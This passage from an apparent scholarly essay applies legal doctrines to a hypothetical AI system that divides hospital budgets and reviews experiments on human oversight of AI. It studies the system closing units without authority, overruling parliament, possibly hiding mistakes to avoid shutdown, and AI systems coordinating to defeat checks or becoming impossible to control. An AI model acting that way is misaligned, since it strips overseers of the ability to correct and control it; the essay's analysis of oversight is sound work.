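Canada's Supreme Court used Jennings's questions in *Constitutional Amendment References 1981* (1981), usually called the Patriation Reference. The federal government wanted to ask the British Parliament to amend Canada's constitution one last time, adding a charter of rights and a procedure for Canadians to make later amendments themselves. Eight of the ten provinces objected. Seven of the nine judges held that the law didn't require the provinces' consent, but six of the nine held that convention required a substantial degree of it.

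Those six judges found that no amendment changing the provinces' legislative powers had ever passed when an affected province refused its consent. A 1965 federal government paper had acknowledged the rule, which was evidence that the government believed it was bound. The rule existed to protect federalism, since provinces would have no secure powers if the central government could rewrite them alone. The court couldn't order anyone to follow the convention, but the federal government went back to negotiate, and by November every province except Quebec had agreed.

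Quebec then claimed that convention gave it a veto. The court rejected the claim in 1982 because Quebec couldn't show that the federal government and the other provinces had ever accepted such a rule. The hospital system's deference could fail to become a binding convention for the same reason if nobody had ever treated it as an obligation.

British judges have been less willing to rule on conventions. The Miller case of 2017 was about whether ministers could begin Britain's withdrawal from the European Union without an Act of Parliament, but the UK Supreme Court also had to consider the Sewel Convention. Under this convention, the UK Parliament doesn't normally legislate on devolved matters without the devolved legislature's consent. It began in 1998, when Lord Sewel, a Scotland Office minister, told the House of Lords that he expected such a convention to develop. Governments put it in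 a memorandum in 2001, and the practice later spread to laws that changed the devolved bodies' own powers.

Parliament recognised the convention in the Scotland Act 2016, but the court held that this didn't make it a legal rule. It described judges as "neither the parents nor the guardians of political conventions", and said they could acknowledge that a convention existed but wouldn't rule on its scope. In January 2020 Parliament passed the Act that implemented Britain's withdrawal agreement, although the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had all refused consent.

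A court that followed either approach would leave the maternity unit without its money. The penalty for breaking a convention is political, such as defeat or loss of office, which may not deter an AI system. The convention would therefore bind people. The minister would have to make the system apply the vote, or replace the system, and would face parliament for failing to do so. If the minister could do neither, parliament would be blaming someone who could not comply.

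### Custom between states

Customary international law is also unwritten, but it is law. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, explains how to identify it in *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018) reproduces the Commission's sixteen conclusions. A customary rule needs both a general practice among states and *opinio juris*, the belief that law requires or permits the practice. Each needs its own evidence. For example, governments nearly always roll out a red carpet for a visiting head of state, but this is not a customary rule because no government thinks the law requires it.

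The practice has to be widespread, representative and consistent, though not perfectly so. It doesn't have to last for any particular time, but the Commission rejects the idea of "instant custom". A state that objects clearly and repeatedly while a rule is forming, known as a persistent objector, can avoid being bound by it. Some states, for example, opposed the emerging rule that let countries claim 12 miles of territorial sea. A state that starts objecting after the rule has formed is still bound by it.

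A custom can also bind as few as two states. In 1960 the International Court of Justice held that Portugal had a customary right, based on more than 125 years of practice, to move civilians and goods across Indian territory to reach its enclaves there. Portugal had no such right for troops and police, because they had crossed only with permission. Hospital administrators could similarly ask why the system applied the twelve votes. The votes support a rule if the system applied them because parliament was entitled to obedience, but not if it treated each one as a request it was free to grant.

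Suppose forty countries used AI systems to divide hospital budgets, and all the systems deferred to legislatures. Under the Commission's approach, a private company's conduct doesn't create custom, although states' reactions to it can matter. The conduct of an entity legally empowered to exercise governmental authority counts as the state's own. An officially authorised system could therefore contribute to a customary rule, which would bind the forty states but not their software.

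An observer could also easily overestimate how much custom there was in those forty countries. If they had all bought the same product, their practice would be uniform because one company had chosen a default setting. The Commission counts a failure to act as practice only if the state deliberately held back, and it wouldn't infer *opinio juris* from uniformity alone. Speed could be misleading too, because forty systems could make millions of consistent decisions in a week, long before any government had time to object.

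### Could a system believe itself bound?

Nobody knows whether AI systems have beliefs in the sense that people do. But lawyers can't observe a government's beliefs directly either, so they infer them from its public statements, legal advice and protests. The Commission also regards practice that burdens a state as more likely to show that the state believes it has a legal duty.

Auditors could look for comparable evidence in the hospital system by checking whether it gives the vote as its reason for changing a budget and whether it reports a failure to apply a vote as its own error. They could also give it simulated votes that it can't distinguish from real ones, including some that would make its results much worse. If the system deferred in all of these cases, and not only when it agreed or recognised a test, it would be acting much like an official who felt bound, whatever was going on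 inside it.

If the supplier trained the system to apply parliament's votes, its deference looks more like obedience to an instruction than recognition of a rule. The Commission similarly says that a government provides no evidence of custom when it obeys a treaty merely because it signed it. The system's statements would also be weak evidence, because the supplier could have trained it to say that it felt bound.

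However, civil servants also learn to obey elected governments through training, and we don't usually think this makes their sense of duty fake. It seems better to ask who chose the training and why. If the ministry insisted on the training because officials thought that no machine should overrule parliament, then the ministry held the belief that Jennings was looking for, and the twelve precedents would be good evidence of a convention that binds it. If the supplier chose the training to make the product easier to sell, the precedents would be very weak evidence of such a convention.

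The supplier can also retrain the system, so the version that denies funding to the maternity unit may never have applied a parliamentary vote before. But conventions attach to offices, and a new prime minister can't ignore them on the ground that they bound somebody else. A new version of the system could inherit the old one's duties in the same way if people treated "hospital budget allocator" as an office rather than a product.

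Public reliance might replace belief as the reason a practice binds. Hospitals have borrowed money and hired staff on the assumption that a parliamentary vote settles their budget, and it would be unfair to let them down whether or not the system ever believed it had an obligation. *Doing Gloss*, an essay on the use of historical practice in American law, lists reliance as one of four possible justifications for courts to give weight to practice. English courts also sometimes protect reliance. When Margaret Thatcher's government banned trade unions at the intelligence agency GCHQ in 1984 without consulting them, the House of Lords held that decades of consultation had given staff a legitimate expectation of being consulted. The staff still lost, because national security outweighed the expectation.

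Reliance is probably the better substitute because it depends on facts about people that a court can check. But it doesn't favour parliament in particular. Hospitals also rely on the other 19,988 allocations, and they could argue just as sincerely that parliament shouldn't disturb a budget the system has already announced.

### Silence can enlarge a mandate

The twelve votes all raised or lowered a hospital's budget. Suppose the system has also closed about sixty small units since its fourth year by giving them no money. No statute authorises it to close units, but its annual report has listed every closure, and parliament never objected to one until it tried to reverse the closure of the maternity unit. A lawyer defending the system could argue that it has always deferred to parliament on budget amounts, but that closures have become its own responsibility.

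American courts take arguments of this kind seriously. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The US Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed with the result, but argued that custom could sometimes widen a president's powers. According to vLex's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer*, he thought a "systematic, unbroken, executive practice" could serve as a "gloss" on the constitution's words about executive power if Congress had long known about the practice and never questioned it. Truman's lawyers couldn't meet this test, because Frankfurter found only three comparable seizures, all from 1941. *Constitution by Convention* also quotes his view that traditional ways of governing "cannot supplant the Constitution or legislation", though they can help to explain what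 the text means.

The US Supreme Court relied heavily on practice in *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014). The constitution lets a president fill vacancies without the Senate's approval while the Senate is in recess. Presidents had long done so during breaks within a session as well as between sessions, and five justices held that the power covers both, largely because of that history. They still struck down President Obama's appointments because the break had lasted only three days and history didn't support making appointments during one that short. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that the appointments were invalid but attacked the majority's reasoning, comparing it to adverse possession, the rule that lets someone who occupies land for long enough become its owner.

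Under Frankfurter's test, the hospital system has a respectable claim to the power to close units, because its practice is regular, parliament knew about it, and the statutes are vague enough to need interpretation. The same ten years of practice could therefore produce both a convention that limits the system and a gloss that enlarges its powers.

Much depends on what parliament's silence meant. In *Historical Gloss and the Separation of Powers*, Bradley and Morrison (2012) argue that anyone who relies on practice should explain why it matters, whether that reason requires the other branch to have acquiesced, and how to tell whether it did. Members of parliament may have kept quiet because closures are unpopular and they would rather voters blamed a machine. That would be a kind of acquiescence, but hardly a considered judgment that the system should have the power.

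The International Law Commission sets stricter conditions for treating silence as acceptance. The state must have known about the practice, or the practice must have been so public that the state should have known. The situation must also have called for a response, and the state must have had enough time and ability to give one. Sixty zeros scattered through seven annual lists of 2,000 allocations might not be enough to show knowledge. The ability to respond is even more doubtful if nobody in parliament or the ministry could have produced a workable alternative budget. Rousseau likewise argued that silence shows consent only if people could have spoken.

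Parliament could protect itself with little effort by attaching a sentence to each annual budget declaring that its failure to reverse a closure doesn't authorise the system to make others. That would resemble a persistent objection, and it would break the unquestioned practice that Frankfurter required. The US Senate preserved its own power with a similar formality. It held very brief sessions every few days over the holidays, with no business planned, and in *Noel Canning* the court accepted that these counted as sessions. But a formality like this protects only parliament's legal position. Parliament may be legally free to reopen the sixty units but unable to do so if their staff have found other jobs.

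### The demand for explicit law

One could object that public power can pass only by explicit law. The UK Supreme Court came close to that view in the main part of Miller. The government argued that Parliament had accepted that ministers could withdraw from the EU treaties on their own, because its detailed statutes restricting what ministers could do under those treaties did not mention withdrawal. The majority replied that a statute's silence can rarely justify a fundamental change in the law, and that a later statute could create the power only through express language that unequivocally showed that intention.

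The judges drew on an earlier case about fundamental rights, which warned that general words can go through the democratic process without anyone noticing their full implications. The same risk is a good reason to be suspicious of accumulated delegation. On this view, the system never acquired a power to close units, however many it closed. But parliament could lose something too, because the majority held that a resolution of the House of Commons is an important political act and not legislation. If parliament's vote on the maternity unit was only a resolution, a strict lawyer would have to conclude that the system was never legally bound to defer to the twelve earlier resolutions either, unless some duty applied regardless of practice.

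Non-delegation doctrines reflect the same idea by limiting the power a legislature may give away. The American constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so when Congress lets an agency make rules, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The doctrine is weak in practice. The Supreme Court has struck down federal statutes for lacking such a principle only twice, both times in 1935.

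A 2025 case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, shows how easily delegation can pass this test. Congress told the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, to make phone and internet services more widely available, and the regulator relies on a private company to estimate how much this will cost. Under the regulator's rules, the estimates count as approved if it does nothing for 14 days. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three, partly because the company only advises and the regulator has the final say. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked for formal authority. A hospital system whose allocations took effect unless the minister objected within two weeks could probably pass too, even if no minister had ever objected.

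Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that AI strains non-delegation doctrines because those doctrines presuppose human decision-makers. They add that agencies increasingly use AI to write, interpret and carry out policy, while the law's standards for delegation, giving reasons and judicial review are still tied to human officials. They propose treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. Their proposal is based on what these systems do and doesn't depend on whether they are conscious or deserve legal personhood.

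The American legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in "Regulating by Robot" (2017) that machine learning could satisfy the doctrine fairly easily, because someone has to give the system a mathematically precise goal. A formula for dividing hospital money would be clearer than most statutes, but that precision helps only if the legislature chose the goal. The formula has to settle how many minutes of extra travel are worth one fewer death, and if parliament never discussed this, an engineer may have settled it.

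Gradual handover can also leave a court with no new statute to examine, a problem that a clearer goal wouldn't solve. A court applying the doctrine compares a statute with the constitution, but the hospital system might have taken on ranking, allocation and closures in different years under the same general power to "administer the health budget".

Some countries require explicit legal permission for automation. Since 2017, German administrative law has allowed fully automated decisions only where a legal provision permits them and they involve no discretion. The hospital system would fail this test because dividing a budget is almost entirely discretionary. In Albania, a dispute over the country's AI "minister" has reached the Constitutional Court.

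Refusing to recognise a machine's decisions can hurt the people they affect. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid it, and the tax office then demanded the interest. The Federal Court held by two to one that the letter wasn't a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one, so he couldn't hold the office to it. If courts applied this reasoning to the maternity unit, its patients might have no decision to challenge. Australia's Migration Act avoids that problem by treating decisions made by an authorised computer program as the minister's own. This gives people someone to sue, but it also makes the minister the legal author of decisions the minister has never seen.

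## Duties that fall on those who hold power without appointment

Even if the strict lawyers are right that ten years of practice have given the hospital system neither a duty to obey parliament nor a power to close units, the system is still dividing the money. Several branches of law deal with people in a similar position, who run a trust, a company, a stranger's affairs or a conquered territory without having been properly appointed. They owe duties because of what they do, and their lack of appointment is no defence.

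### Trustees and directors without an appointment

A trustee looks after property for other people's benefit. Someone who starts doing this without a proper appointment is a trustee *de son tort*, law French for "by his own wrong". In the UK Supreme Court's *Williams v Central Bank of Nigeria* (2014), Lord Sumption explained that such a person is a true trustee, and that courts enforce the duties as if a formal deed existed. A person takes on these duties by acting as a trustee on the beneficiaries' behalf. Courts can infer the intention to do so from the person's acts, which makes the doctrine easier to apply to software than a test of belief would be. The trustee must use the property only as the trust allows and account for it, and the beneficiaries can sue.

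One of the cases Lord Sumption discussed, *Soar v Ashwell* (1893), looks very much like accumulated delegation. The trustees of a family fund let their solicitor, Ashwell, exercise all their powers of administration and investment, and he misapplied the money. Ashwell did the work while the trustees held the office, much like the AI system and the minister. The Court of Appeal treated him as a trustee, so he couldn't argue that the claim against him had come too late.

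That mattered because a trustee's possession of the property counts as the beneficiary's, and holding it for decades doesn't make it the trustee's own. English statute now sets a six-year limit on claims for most breaches of trust, but no limit on claims for a trustee's fraud or for recovering trust property the trustee still has. This is the opposite of the adverse possession Scalia complained about. Under trust reasoning, closing sixty units would give the hospital system no more right to close another than it had after closing the first.

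Someone with no legal power can still owe these duties. Sheikh Mohamed Al Jaber's powers as a company director ended in 2011, when a court wound up the company. In 2016 he signed as its "Director" on forms that moved 891,761 shares to another company associated with him. In the UK Supreme Court's *Mitchell and another v Sheikh Mohamed Bin Issa Al Jaber* (2025), he argued that a single act couldn't both create a duty and breach it. The judges disagreed and restored an order that he pay about €67 million. By the same reasoning, a supplier whose system exceeded its authority couldn't expect to escape liability by arguing that it had no duties because it had no authority.

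However, trust law may not apply to governments. In *Tito v Waddell (No 2)* (1977), the people of Banaba, a Pacific island that phosphate mining had devastated, argued that the British Crown had been their trustee. The English High Court held that the Crown's obligations were governmental and that courts could not enforce them as a trust. A hospital that argued the ministry's system was a trustee might lose for the same reason.

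Company law has a similar rule for *de facto* directors, who run a company without a valid appointment. According to the UK Supreme Court in *Holland v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2010), a person becomes one by taking on a director's role and becoming part of the company's governing structure, and their conduct matters more than the title they use. *De facto* directors owe a director's duties, including the duty not to pay out company money unlawfully. If they breach that duty and the company fails, a liquidator or creditor can ask a court to make them repay the money.

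Michael Holland and his wife set up 42 companies that employed contractors, each with another of the couple's companies as its only director. Software calculated every dividend and generated minutes of a board meeting approving it, with a copy of Holland's signature. These minutes were the only authority for the payments. The scheme collapsed with about £3.5 million in tax unpaid, and the tax authority claimed that Holland was a *de facto* director of all 42 companies. The court held by three votes to two that he wasn't. He had made all the decisions, but as a director of the company that was the 42 companies' sole director, so in law they were that company's decisions.

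Lord Walker, dissenting, feared that the ruling would help people hide from creditors behind artificial structures. Parliament had already made this harder in 2006 by requiring every company to have at least one human director, so that there would be an individual to hold to account. The case is a good argument against making AI systems legal persons. If they were, a supplier could use its system as the intermediate company was used, make every important decision through it, and deny owing anyone a duty.

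The ministry's system may look more like a shadow director, someone whose instructions the appointed directors are accustomed to follow. English statute makes shadow directors liable for wrongful trading, but the remedy the tax authority sought against Holland doesn't cover them. The definition excludes people who only give professional advice, and any supplier would say that its system only advises. That is true in the early stages of accumulated delegation, but nobody has settled how many drafts a minister must sign unread before the system is doing more than advising.

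Courts originally used the concept of a *de facto* director mainly to protect outsiders. In an 1875 case, three men acted as directors of a mining company without being properly appointed, and the House of Lords held that the bank was entitled to pay the cheques they signed. A similar rule would have helped Pintarich, the Australian taxpayer who relied on a computer-generated letter. But it would also make a system's unauthorised decisions binding, so the law could strengthen the system's position while giving it duties.

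### Managing someone's affairs unasked

Legal systems descended from Roman law have a broader doctrine, *negotiorum gestio*, for someone who manages another person's affairs without a mandate. The classic example is repairing a dilapidated house while its owner is away. Jansen (2012), in *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)*, traces the doctrine to Roman social duties among close associates, and between masters and their clients. The person who steps in must take care, account for what they did and hand over any gains, and the owner can sue for mismanagement. These duties apply even if the person didn't mean well; as Jansen points out, owners need more protection from selfish interveners than from helpful friends. Countries differ over the details, and English law has no general equivalent.

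The German Civil Code's *Agency without specific authorisation* sets out four rules that would fit the hospital system surprisingly well, with parliament as the principal, meaning the party whose affairs they are:

- The intervener must act as the principal's interests require, in view of the principal's real or presumed wishes.
- The intervener must tell the principal as soon as feasible, and wait for a decision unless waiting is dangerous.
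- An intervener who should have realised that the principal didn't want the intervention must pay for any resulting damage, even if they did nothing else wrong.
- An intervener who was trying to protect the principal from danger is liable only for deliberate harm or gross negligence.

Under these rules, the system could close a ward overnight if the roof was about to collapse. Before any other closure, it would have to tell parliament and wait. Disclosing the closure in the annual report, after the staff had left, would be too late. Once parliament had voted to keep the maternity unit, the system could no longer claim that parliament would want it closed, even if the system was right that the money would save more lives elsewhere.

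*The Draft Common Frame of Reference's Regulation of Unjustified Enrichment* (Värv, 2008) discusses draft European model rules that address ignorance more directly. Under these rules, someone who had a reasonable opportunity to discover the principal's wishes but didn't take it has no reasonable ground for intervening. An AI system that can write to every member of parliament in a second would nearly always have had that opportunity.

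The German rules have one exception that a supplier could exploit. The principal's objection doesn't count if, without the intervention, the principal would not have performed a public-interest duty in time. That makes sense for one neglected duty, but nearly everything a health ministry does is in the public interest. Applied to a government, the exception could let the system overrule parliament almost whenever the two disagreed.

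### The occupying power

The law of occupation is the only one of these doctrines designed for people who govern. Under the 1907 Hague Regulations, it applies when territory "is actually placed under the authority of the hostile army". The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Occupation and international humanitarian law* explains that the Geneva Conventions of 1949 apply to an occupation even if it meets no armed resistance. The occupier's duties are the same whether or not the invasion was lawful.

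The Hague Regulations require an occupying army to restore public order and safety as far as possible, while respecting the country's existing laws unless absolutely prevented. The ICRC adds that the occupier doesn't acquire sovereignty over the territory. This caretaker role is probably the best model for an AI system that has ended up in control of a ministry. The system would have to keep payments going and change as few rules as it could, and it would never become the rightful ruler, however long it served. But laws go out of date, so a caretaker that stayed for twenty years would be enforcing rules that nobody wanted any more. The Regulations also apply only to armies, so a legislature would have to enact something similar for software.

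Enforcement falls to other states, international courts and war crimes tribunals, and it is uneven. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held that Uganda had been the occupying power in Ituri, a district of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and had failed in its duties there. In 2022 the court set compensation for the case as a whole at $325 million. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American-led occupation authority opened most of the economy to full foreign ownership, although Britain's Attorney General had advised that major economic reforms would need Security Council authorisation. No court made the authority reverse this. Uganda had accepted the International Court's jurisdiction in advance, while the United States had withdrawn its general acceptance in the 1980s.

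### Having a duty and answering for it

A person or organisation that governs without an explicit mandate can still have fairly definite duties. It must serve the people whose affairs it runs, follow their known wishes, keep accounts and change no more than necessary. An AI system can't owe these duties itself under present law, because it isn't a legal person. The German Civil Code holds interveners who lack legal capacity responsible only for torts and unjust enrichment, and software has no money to pay such claims. The duties therefore have to fall on the supplier, the ministry or a named official.

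Having a duty is also different from being answerable for it. Mark Bovens's "Analysing and Assessing Accountability" (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Al Jaber owed his company a duty when he signed the forms in 2016, but he didn't have to answer for it until the liquidators sued him in 2019.

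The hospital system could answer every member of parliament's questions at any hour, with figures, which few ministers can do. But a committee that can't produce an alternative budget will struggle to judge the answers, and it may have no way to impose consequences.

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed when a democracy should give power to officials insulated from elections. His main reason for doing so is that it helps a government keep its commitments, since politicians who want low inflation may abandon it just before an election. He thought that legislators should set a clear goal they can monitor, and that the public's preferences should be fairly settled. The officials shouldn't make big choices about society's values or about who gains and loses. They should explain how they use their powers, and everyone should know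 in advance what happens in an emergency that those powers don't cover.

The hospital system would fail Tucker's test, because closing a maternity unit in one town to save lives in another means choosing who loses. The system's efficiency is a reason for ministers to use it, but not a reason to put it beyond their control. Tucker meant his principles for legislators who are deciding whether to delegate, but when delegation accumulates, legislators never make that decision. Parliament could still apply the principles afterwards by listing everything the system does and writing a mandate for the tasks it was willing to leave to the system.

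Tucker also relied on central bankers caring about their reputations, which gives them a reason to stick to their mandate even when nobody is about to dismiss them. An AI system has no career to protect, so something else has to keep it to its mandate.

### What could serve as a sanction

The mildest possible sanction is correction, in which a ministry reverses a bad decision and has the supplier change the AI system so that it doesn't repeat the mistake. We punish officials partly to change how they behave. Correction tries to change behaviour directly, so it could work on a system that punishment wouldn't deter. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and retraining a system to fix one behaviour can alter others.

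Replacing an AI system is the equivalent of dismissing an official. It is a serious threat only if the ministry keeps its records in a form another system can use and the rival product isn't built on the same underlying model. The supplier would also lose a contract, which probably matters more than any effect on the software.

Shutting down the system would cut off the hospitals' money, so the threat is believable only in response to a disaster, like contingent delegation in Aghion and Tirole's model. Removing only its power to close units would be easier to carry out. If a system did have preferences about its own future, threatening to shut it down would also give it a reason to hide its mistakes.

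Liability deters people and companies because they want to avoid losing money. It deters suppliers more than ministries, because a ministry pays compensation out of taxes. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and lets injured people claim from a manufacturer without proving negligence. But it covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Someone who wrongly lost her housing support would have suffered a purely financial loss, so she would need another legal basis for her claim.

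Liability can also fall on the wrong person. In Holland's case, the UK Supreme Court quoted a judge who warned against making people liable for events over which they had "no real control, either in fact or law". When software makes decisions that legally count as a minister's, the minister is close to that position. The minister has control in law, but punishing them for a decision they couldn't have understood or stopped wouldn't improve the next one.

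### If nobody outside is strong enough

All these duties and sanctions depend on someone outside being stronger than whoever holds the power. In Al Jaber's case, a court could order the seizure of his assets. If AI systems had taken over payments, policing and the work of the courts, a judge could still rule against them, but would have to rely on those same systems to carry out the ruling.

A duty can still matter when nobody is able to enforce it at the time. In 1946 the judges at Nuremberg applied the Hague Regulations to German occupations that no court could effectively judge while they lasted, but this was possible only after Germany had lost the war. For an AI system that nobody could defeat, there are three other possibilities.

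One option is to build commitments into the system. Hobbes thought that a sovereign couldn't be bound by its own promises, because whoever can bind themselves can also release themselves. Software might partly escape this argument, because engineers could try to build a system that is unable to change certain rules, such as a rule to apply every parliamentary vote. But anyone who can install an update can remove the rule, and if the system writes its own updates, Hobbes's objection applies again. Nobody can yet inspect a large AI model and confirm that it will follow a rule in every situation. Rules also need interpretation. In Asimov's fiction, the Machines took control by generalising a rule that was meant to protect individual people.

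Another possibility is to divide power among several systems. James Madison, defending the American constitution in 1788, wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". AI systems may have no ambitions to set against each other, but dividing tasks could work without them. One system could propose the hospital budget, a second could release money only for allocations that match parliament's votes, and a third could audit both. The second system would block the cut to the maternity unit simply because it didn't match the votes. This arrangement fails if the systems share flaws or coordinate.

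The third duty is to keep human institutions able to take over, so that the delegation stays revocable in practice. Parliament could employ budget officers who divide part of the hospital money themselves every year, using records they can read and a payment system that the AI doesn't control. Lost skills can sometimes be recovered. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in 2006 and brought it back in 2015, partly because of worries about attacks on satellite navigation. It could do so because some living people still knew how to use a sextant. The budget officers would probably do a worse job than the AI, and the finance ministry would want to cut them every year that nothing went wrong.

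Human staff who could take over the AI's work would be worth paying for because, unlike built-in rules or rival systems, they restore a means of enforcement that doesn't depend on machines. If they could run the whole budget for a few months, parliament could credibly threaten to replace the AI, and a court that ruled against the AI would have people to carry out its order.

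## Experiments on whether human overseers stay in charge

Staff who could take over from an AI system are useful only if somebody notices when the system goes wrong. European law already relies on people to notice. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as consent, but even then the person can ask for a human to intervene. The regulators' guidance calls for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, so a signature from a clerk who never reads the file shouldn't count. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

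Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more demanding, but covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many that assess claims for public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), reverse the system's output and halt it. These requirements do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products.

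Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. A provider can warn a clerk about the bias, for example, but can't give her more time for each file. Compliance is also hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A ministry could pass a checklist by showing that its system has an override button, but only an experiment would show whether clerks press it when they should.

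### Three ways for oversight to fail

Some overseers don't look at the case, some look but can't tell that the machine is wrong, and some can tell but don't have the time or standing to object. Each failure needs a different remedy. Training won't help clerks who already recognise bad decisions but have only a minute per file, nor will extra time help those who can't recognise them.

Different experiments can separate these failures. A researcher can test whether people look by planting obvious errors and recording who opens the file. To test whether people can tell if an answer is right, the researcher can give them plenty of time and check their answers against known correct ones, with and without the machine's advice. Randomly varying the caseload tests the effect of time, and randomly varying the consequences of objecting tests the effect of standing.

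### Officials and radiologists

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in Dutch public decision-making in three experiments published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. But in the second, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of the prediction's source. This is an example of selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

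When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, they found neither pattern. They suggested that a recent scandal had made civil servants more careful. The Dutch tax authority had used a discriminatory algorithm against parents claiming childcare benefits.

The lack of automation bias in these experiments offers limited reassurance, because they compared how much people deferred to two kinds of adviser. People who deferred far too much to both would have produced the same result as people who deferred to neither. For the housing ministry, it matters more whether clerks would follow bad advice at all.

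*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a mock system for predicting crime. The officers followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. So officers might well correct a faulty system, but might also reject a fair one that contradicted their prejudices.

A more direct test is to plant errors in the advice that overseers receive. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists got 82% of the images right when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. The gap between the two groups suggests that part of the problem was an inability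 to recognize wrong suggestions. But the most experienced did badly enough that some of them may not have been looking closely. Eye tracking would help show whether they missed a suspicious area or saw it and dismissed it.

Oversight can also work well. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common, so the lighter workload doesn't seem to have led to more missed cancers. But the trial measured how radiologists and AI performed together, so it can't show how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes.

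### Approving what language models write

Published trials of officials or judges approving text from language models seem to be very rare, so most of the evidence comes from doctors. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors made little use of the good advice available to them, which is the opposite of automation bias. The results were more encouraging in a 2025 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, in which 92 doctors answered questions about managing patients' care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it.

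In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of bad advice on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course in AI literacy. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, while the others scored about 85%. The doctors knew that language models make mistakes, so this result counts against relying on awareness, as Article 14 partly does. However, every doctor had AI advice, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have done better without it.

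Programmers review AI output as part of their daily work. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers carried out 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, so they were clearly checking its output. But they took 19% longer with AI, and still believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging how much a tool helps them.

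In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If human review makes a good system's decisions worse, a ministry has a respectable reason to remove the reviewer and so hand over one more task to AI.

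That point may be further away in some kinds of work than in others. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether a judge saw a computer-generated risk score when setting bail. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that seeing the score didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that relying on the score alone, or on a language model, would have led to worse decisions than the judge's.

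### Asking a machine for what one wouldn't do oneself

An overseer's right to object matters most when the person giving the instructions wants something wrong. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied both the people who give instructions and those who receive them. Participants privately rolled a die ten times and earned one to six cents a roll, depending on the number they reported, so they could cheat by reporting a higher number.

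In the first experiment, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting to a machine in one of three ways. The table gives the approximate share who were honest.

| How people reported | Honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each roll | 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | 50% |
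| They set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit | 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, had very similar results among those who did.

The dial is probably closest to how a minister would direct a capable system. A minister who asks it to reduce spending on housing support never has to tell it to reject valid claims, and may prefer not to know how it made the savings. Delegation can then weaken the minister's control because not knowing is convenient, even if the system does just what the minister privately hoped.

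This seems to depend more on the vague goal than on the machine. When Köbis and colleagues had people write instructions in ordinary language, about 25% asked for some cheating, with no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked other people. In an experiment about declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, people did ask machines to cheat slightly more. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

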